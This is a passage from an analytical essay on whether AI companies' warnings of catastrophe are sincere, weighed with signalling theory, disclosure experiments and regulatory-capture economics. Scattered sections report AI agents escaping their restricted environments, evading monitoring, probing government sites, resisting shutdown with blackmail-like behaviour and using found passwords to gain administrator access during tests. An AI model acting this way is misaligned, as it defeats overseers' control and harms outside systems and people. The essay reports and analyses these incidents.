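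The argument depends on conditions that AI companies often fail to meet. Readers have to know that the certificate exists. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that if readers think a company may simply have no information, companies with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for companies with none. Publishing must also do the company little harm. Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that if disclosure itself hurts a company, some companies with fairly good news will keep it to themselves. A frontier developer can usually say that details of a test would help attackers or competitors, and because this is sometimes true, it is a plausible excuse even when it is false.

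A company's silence about an accusation can be hard to interpret, as a case from September shows. Transluce, an independent research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. A few days later, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI had not replied to requests for comment. If the company had records clearing its agents, it had good reason to release them. But it may still have been investigating, and companies seldom comment during an investigation, for legal reasons.

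OpenAI's September pause produced one claim that outsiders could check. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. It said that they found previously unknown flaws and that it had fixed them. Readers have only OpenAI's word for most of this, but one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that a great deal of web software uses. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the Brotli project has since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw, which programmers can look up.

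The same report describes a pilot review earlier in the year in which METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. No outsider has checked the fixes, so the evidence for them is the word of OpenAI, which has an interest in people believing it made them.

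### Costly signals and OpenAI's pause

A speaker who cannot prove a claim may still be able to do something that only makes sense if the claim is true. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows how this works, using a model in which education does not make workers more productive. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers, who find studying easier, only a half.

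Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, and each unit costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5. The less productive worker would net only 0.5 by studying, so he takes the job that pays 1. The more productive worker would net 1.25, so she studies. Employers can then tell them apart, even though the education doesn't make either of them more productive. If employers required only 0.8 units, the less productive worker would net 1.2 by studying, so both would study and employers could no longer tell them apart.

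An action is therefore a good signal only if an insincere company would lose too much by faking it and a sincere company would lose less by taking it. If both would give up the same amount for the same reward, the sacrifice mostly shows that the company can bear the loss.

In September, OpenAI's spokesperson answered questions about the company's motives by pointing to its pause in training, a costly signal. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to the Japanese summary, which takes the dates from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November.

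OpenAI certainly lost something by pausing. One of its researchers wrote on X, in a post that Kahn quoted, "All inference for our most capable models remains stopped" (inference means running a model to get output from it). The company's most advanced work stopped for 11 days, about 3% of a year. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, adds that OpenAI would begin a new training run instead of restarting the one in which the agent escaped, so it also gave up whatever it had spent on the old run.

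In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reported on 28 September that OpenAI was also holding back a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. Altman was due to give the keynote at OpenAI's annual developer conference the next day, which would have been a good occasion to launch a model.

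However, the pause affected only internal research. ChatGPT and the service through which other businesses use OpenAI's models kept running, as the Chinese report noted, so revenue from existing products could continue. Rivals may also have gained less than the full 11 days. According to the same report, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training after escapes of its own.

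OpenAI's August post described an earlier, more limited pause of two weeks in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. The company wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no dollar figure. It did give outsiders one number they can use, which is that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. That overhead lasts as long as the monitoring does, whereas a company can try to catch up after an 11-day pause. The overhead may be the better signal, though it has attracted much less attention, and for now outsiders also have to take its size on trust.

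The pause has several possible explanations besides a belief that the models are gravely dangerous. The simplest is that OpenAI was fixing a gap in its controls. An agent had just got through that gap, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and one month after OpenAI announced improvements meant to prevent a repeat. OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

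Outside pressure is another possible reason for a pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided to halt training hours after disclosing, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Legislators were already pressing AI companies to slow down, and the White House was to host AI executives the following Tuesday. A company in that position might pause training for a week to show that it was doing something, whatever it thought of its models.

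If OpenAI stopped on 20 September, as it later wrote, it accepted the drawbacks of stopping five days before it could get any public credit, which makes publicity a poor explanation. Publicity is a better explanation if it decided on the 25th, as Condon's account suggests. Both dates could be right if some work stopped on the 20th and the rest later. The earlier date comes from OpenAI, whose sincerity is in question, but the company presumably has records that an outside evaluator could inspect.

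Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, offered a third reading of the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary. On that view, a pause is a sign of poor safeguards. Anthropic had an obvious motive for saying so, and it disclosed escapes of its own that summer. But if customers shared this reading, pausing would also hurt OpenAI's reputation. That would make the pause harder to dismiss as a stunt, but it would also count against OpenAI's claim of fitness.

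These explanations can be put into the earlier arithmetic, again with invented numbers. A reader starts with a probability of 0.20 that the models have some gravely dangerous ability. After an embarrassing escape, a company whose models had the ability would pause with probability 0.6, and a company whose models did not would pause with probability 0.4, just to fix the fault and calm the legislators. The ratio is 1.5, so the reader moves to 0.27, the same as for a warning from a company that gains from alarm. With no escape and no hearings, even a company whose models had the ability might pause only one time in ten, but one whose models did not might pause one time in a hundred. The ratio would then be 10, and the reader would reach 0.71.

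By this reasoning, the September pause is good evidence that OpenAI thought its containment had failed, which few people doubted, but only modest evidence for the larger warnings its chief executive was giving the United Nations that week. Even a perfect signal would show only that a company believes what it says, and a company can make large sacrifices for a false belief. A costly enough pause would therefore challenge critics who call the warnings insincere, but not those who call them mistaken.

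### How people actually discount

Experiments suggest that real people notice a speaker's interests but often adjust for them badly, unlike the ideal reader discussed so far.

The best-known test on professionals is *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, which Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2012. They sent 503 American specialists in internal medicine short summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was, at three levels, and the funding line, which named a drug company, named the National Institutes of Health (the American government's medical research agency) or was missing.

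The doctors could tell good trials from bad. The odds of a higher rating for willingness to prescribe were about three times as great after a highly rigorous trial as after a moderately rigorous one. But the doctors also gave lower ratings to industry-funded trials. Naming a drug company as the funder, rather than listing no funder, lowered the odds of a higher rating by 32% for willingness to prescribe, 29% for confidence in the results and 37% for the rigour of the trial. Compared with government funding, industry funding roughly halved the odds of greater willingness to prescribe. The effect of industry funding was about as large for the most rigorous trials as for the weakest.

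Some of this is defensible. A summary leaves a lot out, and a doctor may reasonably suspect that a company has less flattering trials it hasn't published. Research on sponsored drug trials gives that suspicion some support. The lower marks for rigour are harder to defend, because the doctors read the same description of the method whoever had paid for the trial. A doctor who marks down the design because of the sponsor, and then marks down the result too, also risks counting the motive twice. Readers might discount an AI company's unusually careful safety test in the same way, which would give the company less reason to pay for that care.

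People do consider whether a claim serves the speaker's interest when that is obvious. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an argument about the powers of the courts, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less powerful courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more powerful ones. His readers seem to have followed much the same reasoning as the hearsay exception for statements against interest. The experiment gives little guidance on how people judge a speaker whose interest is harder to identify, and it is much less clear what an AI company wants from a frightened public than what a criminal wants from a court.

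One remedy is to make speakers declare their interests. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from other students who could examine it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high, and in half of those cases the estimators learned of this.

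Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when their interest was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. The estimators discounted advice from advisers with a disclosed conflict, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. With disclosure, their average estimate rose from about $17 to about $18 and their errors grew, which left them worse off and their advisers better off.

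Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the listener to discount what he says may exaggerate to compensate, like the company in Crawford and Sobel's model. He may also feel free to exaggerate because he has given fair warning. In later experiments, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure could even make people more likely to follow the advice. They trusted it less but felt more pressure to take it, because refusing would have looked like accusing the adviser of bias.

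Guessing at coins is very different from judging a frontier model. The advisers in the experiment were students with no reputation to protect, while Anthropic and OpenAI will be making safety claims for years to people who remember the earlier ones. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that a company can deal with its conflict of interest just by disclosing it. A prospectus that describes both the company's need for money and the danger of its product gives readers the facts they need to discount the company's claims, but they still have to work out by how much.

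People are also too trusting when someone withholds information. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the certificate argument in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number, and the first earned more the higher the guess. In theory, only players with a 1 should stay silent. In practice, players often hid other low numbers too, and earned more by doing so because guessers overestimated the hidden numbers. Guessers became more sceptical when they were told the hidden number after each round. Readers of AI safety reports seldom get that kind of feedback, because a company that leaves a test out of a report usually doesn't disclose it later.

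Polls on AI companies tend to measure general trust, which doesn't show whether people believe the companies' warnings. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults and 55% of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Someone who expects a company to behave recklessly has good reason to doubt its reassurances, but may for the same reason take it very seriously when it says its product is dangerous.

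## Do warnings of catastrophe pay the companies that make them?

Security firms that find a flaw in someone else's software often announce it because the publicity brings in customers. The flaw is usually real, and the researcher who found it may badly want it fixed even if her employer cares only about sales. Proof that the announcement brought in business would reveal nothing about the flaw and little about the researcher's motives.

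Arguments about AI companies tend to confuse why Anthropic warns of catastrophe, whether the warnings make it money, and how likely the catastrophe is. Evidence on the second question comes from sales, investment and experiments on readers, while the answer to the third depends on the technology. Critics confuse the three when they reason that if a company gained from a warning, it must have given the warning in order to gain, and so must have invented the danger. But a company can get good publicity from a sincere warning or scare customers away with a cynical one.

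Two common charges are mainly about effects. The charge of hype is that a product with a reputation for danger also sounds powerful, so it sells and attracts investment. The charge of distraction is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is doing now. (Critics also suspect the companies of angling for favourable rules, which depends on what the rules are.)

### Why danger might sell

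In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls AI companies' warnings of catastrophe "doom trolling". He criticizes *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic report about AI systems that improve themselves until people lose control of them. He asks readers to imagine that Ford published a glossy paper about the chance of its F-150 pickup trucks bursting into flames, with an animation of burning trucks, and concluded that it could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed.

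Newport then argues that if the companies believe their products could wreck the economy or kill everyone, they should stop building them and spend everything they have on stopping everyone else. If they don't believe it, he argues, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. This leaves out a company that believes in the danger but expects others to build the technology whatever it does, which is how Anthropic describes itself. That may be a bad argument for carrying on, but people often sincerely believe bad arguments, so continuing to build doesn't prove that a company disbelieves its own warnings.

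The Ford comparison is funny because the paper would obviously hurt sales. Nobody thinks a truck that catches fire must have a better engine. Newport needs AI to be different, and in one respect it is, because the same ability can make a model both dangerous and useful. A model that can find the holes in a bank's network for a thief can also find them for the bank. The charge of hype then goes like this:

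1. A company says that its model is dangerous.
2. Buyers and investors conclude that the model is powerful.
3. They spend more than they would have if the company had advertised the same abilities without mentioning danger.
4. The company gives the warning for that reason.

Critics seldom defend the third step, though the charge of hype depends on it. Anthropic could simply tell banks that its model finds security holes better than any other. Its warnings of danger count as hype only if they gain the company something that this claim would not.

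The second step holds for some dangers but not for others. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic has told investors its models have shown behaviour resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist being shut down. A bank that wants a powerful assistant does not want one that behaves this way. A company that issued warnings only to advertise would talk about its models' power and leave out their disobedience, but Anthropic has talked about both.

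Some evidence suggests that warnings have brought in money, and the best of it comes from Anthropic's first two years. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded research on the dangers of AI, led its first big funding round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major donor to the same cause and later convicted of fraud, led the next one. The two rounds raised about $700 million. The company's reputation has also helped it hire. The State of AI, a website, calls existential risk "an unusually cheap thing" for Anthropic to discuss, because it set the company apart as the cautious one, and adds that this reputation drew Coxon there.

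But the company's caution presumably attracted these people. That appeal depends on a claim of fitness, which requires the danger to be real or at least believable. Their example gives little support to the idea that customers take "dangerous" to mean "powerful".

For the industry as a whole, the evidence is thinner. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at the claim that talk of extinction drives investment. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, had grown almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. They found no evidence that warnings caused the rise and thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. The dates fit, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the best-known joint statement on extinction risk came six months later. (Risto Uuk works at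 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about such risks, but anyone can check this argument.)

If warning of catastrophe helped sell AI, more companies would probably do it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have made enormous sums from AI while dismissing talk of extinction. Someone who thinks the warnings are marketing could answer that caution is the strongest selling point when competitors don't offer it, so one company could profit from warnings that would do nothing for the rest. That seems right, but the charge then applies to one or two companies rather than the whole industry.

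### What Amodei said before he had a company

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls all such stories "clearly false". He points out that many AI researchers outside the companies are worried too. He also argues that the companies' leaders held these views before they had anything to sell, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

His main example is Dario Amodei. On 27 October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a discussion of the danger from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about it. The transcript is 62 pages long. In July 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he mainly worked on safety, on what was then a two-person team. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and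 hoped to get them to cooperate.

That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how a coalition of AI laboratories might avoid such a race by coordinating with an international body. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help them raise money and win. The idea was therefore at least nine years old when Amodei called for coordinated pacing in September 2026.

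Amodei spent a day arguing about the danger in 2013, which is strong evidence that he didn't make it up to sell shares in 2026. It is weaker evidence about anything he has done since, because people can hold a belief for years and still choose when to voice it, how loudly and to whom.

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In September 2024 he published *The Intelligence Age*, a hopeful essay that did not mention extinction. Two years later he was warning the Security Council about catastrophic risk. He may have changed his mind twice, or he may have suited his words to his audience, and the 2015 post doesn't help us decide which.

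Sincerity may even make a warning work better as publicity, since a founder who has been saying the same thing since 2013 is more convincing than one who started last year. Investors and employees can choose such founders, and the company can then profit from the belief even though nobody adopted it for that reason. Alexander's history is a good answer to people who call the warnings insincere, but it is consistent with the view that the warnings are good for business.

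Events that autumn lent support to his argument about strategy. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) collects some of the reactions. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and cited the developers' own admissions as a reason. David Sacks, who usually opposes regulation of AI, said Anthropic's share sale "must be paused" until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the risks needed more scrutiny before the public markets took them on. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic would list public hostility to AI among the main risks to its business.

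A company hoping to profit from fear would have been unwise to cause this much of it a few weeks before an IPO. But companies do unwise things, and this one began issuing warnings when doing so carried little risk. In 2021 hardly any legislators were listening, and the people who were listening included investors like Tallinn. The timing is therefore good evidence against a scheme devised in autumn 2026, but weaker evidence against a habit that once benefited the company and was hard to drop later.

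### Two models held back

A company that withholds a model because of the danger gives up some sales and gets a lot of attention. Outsiders can also ask later whether the danger was real.

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a user typed. It released only a version less than a tenth of the full size, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. Alexander describes Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, as constantly insisting in those years that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release. Newspapers covered the story enthusiastically. Within a month OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

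By August, two recent graduates of Brown University had built their own copy of GPT-2 with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and no wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed.

Critics have cited GPT-2 ever since as a false alarm, and the warning was more or less false for that model. But OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and admitted in the announcement that it wasn't sure the decision was right. The kinds of abuse it listed did become common a few years later, when much better models arrived. Microsoft invested in OpenAI just after it had built the most impressive text generator in the world, and nobody can say how much the fuss about danger helped.

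In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. Instead, the company used Mythos with partners to find and close security holes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

This time outsiders soon had evidence to examine. Mozilla reported that one new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no model the institute had tested before had done even once. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result does not show that Mythos could have broken into a well-guarded one.

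Aisle, a start-up that sells AI security tools, objected that small, cheap models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. Its researchers had given those models the relevant code, so the models did not have to search through millions of lines to find it. Aisle also had a commercial motive, because it competes in the same business. But if the objection is even partly right, attackers already had some of the abilities that Anthropic was holding back.

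The claim about what the model could do has held up well compared with the claims about GPT-2. It is much harder to say whether a general release would have led to disaster, because Anthropic did not release the model generally.

It is unclear whether holding Mythos back raised Anthropic's valuation, though the timing looks suspicious. According to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, investors valued the company at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May, and the Mythos announcement came in between. But Anthropic's revenue was also growing very fast, which would have raised its value without any announcement. It is also hard to tell whether investors were responding to the model's danger or its ability, since they could have been impressed by the bugs it found in Firefox.

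Restricting the model probably cost Anthropic less than it seemed to at the time. Mills notes that Anthropic has admitted underestimating how much computing power it would need, and a company short of chips may be unable to serve a large new model to everyone anyway.

Governments heard these warnings as well as investors. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control, a rule limiting what a company may supply abroad. Whatever prompted that rule, a developer that describes its model as close to a weapon will find it harder to object when officials treat the model as one.

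### A warning written by lawyers

The most quoted warning of the autumn was in Anthropic's prospectus. In a sentence that DMNews prints in full, the company writes that people inside and outside it have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build and run it without proper safeguards.

Shareholders can sue a company over a risk left out of its prospectus, which gives the company a strong reason to include a warning. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and they can recover up to the shares' offering price. A buyer who was clearly warned has a much weaker case.

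Suppose that leaving out one risk created a one-in-ten-thousand chance of having to repay a tenth of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised. The expected loss would be about $800,000, which is a lot to pay for saving a sentence. (Extinction itself would leave nobody to sue, but a smaller disaster would leave plenty of shareholders.)

Lists of risks therefore grow long. Mills puts Anthropic's at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX. Some of the extra length must come from the nature of Anthropic's business, but the list for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, is 50,400 words long.

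Anthropic had a further reason to mention extinction in its prospectus that most companies lack. Its chief executive had been talking about it for years, so leaving it out would have looked like hiding it from investors. Even if everyone on the board had privately thought the idea absurd, their lawyers would probably have wanted it in, so its inclusion is weak evidence of either danger or hype. The State of AI argues that a prospectus is more telling than an essay because a company writes it under legal liability. But liability does much more to discourage a company from leaving out dangers than from listing ones it doesn't expect.

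Mills reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models got into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more passwords, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. A company can't add events like these as a precaution, as it might add a warning, because a false statement of fact would itself be grounds for a lawsuit. It also couldn't safely describe them as things that might happen, because American courts have allowed shareholders to sue companies that presented a risk as hypothetical after it had already come true.

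The filing's wording about extinction is surprisingly mild. Mowshowitz, who read it closely, complains that Anthropic mentions the subject only briefly and heavily downplays the danger to sound like a normal company. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Compared with that estimate, "concerns have been raised" is an understatement. If Anthropic thought that fear sold shares, it would probably have used stronger language in the filing.

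It was much less restrained about ability. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is to have AI systems build better AI systems, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. *When AI builds itself* presented this same development to the public as a danger. In a post that DMNews reproduces, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about self-improvement while boasting of it to investors as their "competitive advantage". Tegmark's complaint is more serious than Newport's, because it doesn't require anyone to have bought shares out of fear. It concerns a single plan, with the public hearing more about the danger and investors hearing more about the commercial advantage. But on this account investors buy the shares because of the AI's ability, and Anthropic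 could have sold them without any warning of danger.

The investors who bought everything on offer may have taken the warning seriously, although some commentators saw the purchases as proof that they either enjoyed it or ignored it. Suppose an investor agrees that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If that happens, her Anthropic shares will be worth nothing, but so will her government bonds. Her decision to buy the shares makes practically no difference to whether it happens. So she only has to compare the shares and the bonds in the other 90% of cases, and she could choose the shares even if the risk terrifies her.

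Smaller disasters should affect the share price, since a ban or a ruinous lawsuit would hurt Anthropic's shareholders much more than other people. Nolan reports that the company warned them a catastrophe could exceed what the entire insurance industry can cover. Investors may have priced this in, but the share price can't show by how much, because trading began more than three weeks after the warning became public and there is no earlier market price for comparison.

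The share price has since moved a lot for other or unknown reasons. It reached almost $115 on the first day, although American share indexes were at seven-month lows, as Stan noted. On 24 November it fell as low as $76, below the IPO price of $83. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported that the cause was unclear. By 4 December it had recovered to $91.88, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). These prices can support different conclusions about how investors view warnings of catastrophe, depending on the date chosen.

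### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, argued in an Associated Press report on ABC News that warnings of catastrophe distract from other problems. That charge doesn't depend on the warnings increasing sales. The report also listed several subjects that the companies would find less comfortable, including the environmental impact of data centres, uncontrolled hacking incidents and mass surveillance. Shoker's own example, AI in weapons, is hard to dismiss because armies already use these systems to kill people.

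In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, the journalist Judd Legum (2026) suspects that the talk is also cover for the companies' own conduct. Amodei's essay came out days after Coxon resigned. Legum found its proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was slowing down.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the charge as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does now.

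They doubt most of this. They point out that executives dominate debates in many industries, and that tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks. Politicians have also kept legislating on present harms. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The second premise assumes that attention is fixed, so that worry about one thing must displace worry about another. They accept that this can happen in some cases. For example, a laboratory that spends its safety budget on cleaning biased training data can't spend the same money on preventing an AI takeover.

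Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the second and third experiments, how likely the harms were and how large their impact would be.

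As one would expect, the doom headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If warnings of doom distracted people from present harms, the headlines should also have lowered the ratings of those harms.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after doom headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
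| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing dozens of hypotheses, and some would have looked significant by luck. Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to what the distraction charge predicts, although only one of those is clearly more than noise. The exception is the drop in perceived impact in the second experiment, which has a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. It did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and had each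 person rate more statements.

The experiment is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about deepfakes. But Shoker's complaint was about what people discuss, and a front page or a Senate hearing has limited room in a way that a person's worries do not. Reading five headlines in one sitting also can't reproduce the effect of an autumn in which the heads of the leading companies talked about catastrophe for weeks. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics, and funding for it, held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. That evidence bears more directly on her complaint, but it comes from 2023.

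These findings leave open a different version of the charge. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings of extinction do less to mobilise the public than warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers work for advocacy groups that want to know which messages succeed, so they had little reason to flatter the companies. If they are right, people can read about extinction and stay just as worried about everything else, yet do very little about any of it. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would then have reason to prefer a public debate about extinction to one about layoffs, even though neither subject distracts people from the other.

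## Regulatory capture: when a safety rule also helps the company proposing it

Companies sometimes seek regulation. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler concluded that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines. It had not let any new company onto the main routes since Congress created it in 1938, which shielded the existing airlines from new competitors. Stigler also studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, officially to protect the roads. The limits tended to be tighter where trucks competed more closely with railways.

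Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to favour the interests of the industry it is supposed to restrain. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), count a policy as captured only if it harms the public interest and resulted from industry influence. This excludes laws that companies lobbied for but that also protect the public, and bad laws that legislators devised without industry influence.

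Bruce Yandle, another American economist, explained in 1983 why such laws can attract so much support. Some places in the United States banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, so the bootleggers didn't have to support it publicly.

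The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in Yandle's story. The comparison is usually an accusation, but the Baptists in the story are sincere, and it doesn't settle whether they are right about drinking. The Baptists and the bootleggers are also different people, whereas Amodei has filled both roles, first warning about AI and then, years later, selling it.

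Environmentalists and mining interests in the eastern states formed a coalition of this kind over coal. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal-fired power stations effectively had to fit scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air. The mining interests had high-sulphur coal to sell and would have lost customers if power companies could comply by buying cleaner coal from the west. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued that the result cost billions of dollars more than a simple limit on emissions would have. The sulphur was a real danger, but the mining interests influenced how it was addressed.

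### How a rule can help a company that has to obey it

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to test its models, write reports and keep records, and that this costs $20 million a year regardless of the developer's size. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, but 50% for one with $40 million, which will probably close or sell itself to a larger company.

The large company might even gain from the law. If the law closed 25 companies of the smaller size, their $1 billion in yearly sales would be open to competitors. The large company could earn back its $20 million by winning a tenth of those sales and keeping 20 cents of each dollar as profit.

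Legislators can prevent most of this by exempting small companies. The table compares a rule that applies to all companies with one that applies only to those with revenue of at least $500 million.

| Yearly revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost if it starts at $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 50% | nothing |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With the exemption, the smallest company has a slight advantage because it avoids a bill that its largest competitor must pay. The company in the middle is no better off than before. A company with revenue of $490 million also has a reason not to grow, since another $10 million in sales would bring a $20 million bill. A law could avoid that by phasing in the duties.

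Exempting small companies from a rule doesn't help a large company whose business model conflicts with it. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, so that anyone can download and run the model, and they can't recall it afterwards. A law requiring every developer to be able to switch off a dangerous model would change little for Anthropic, which keeps control of its weights, but would amount to a ban on publishing weights. A rule can therefore favor the company proposing it through what it requires as well as whom it exempts.

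### What researchers have found

When people accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, they usually mean that the companies want strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Researchers have found much more evidence of companies seeking weak rules or no rules at all.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models. Interviewees described agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence in 15 of the interviews, and direct advocacy, such as private meetings with legislators, in 13. A company can set the agenda by, for example, publishing its own safety policy, which legislators then treat as the natural starting point for a law.

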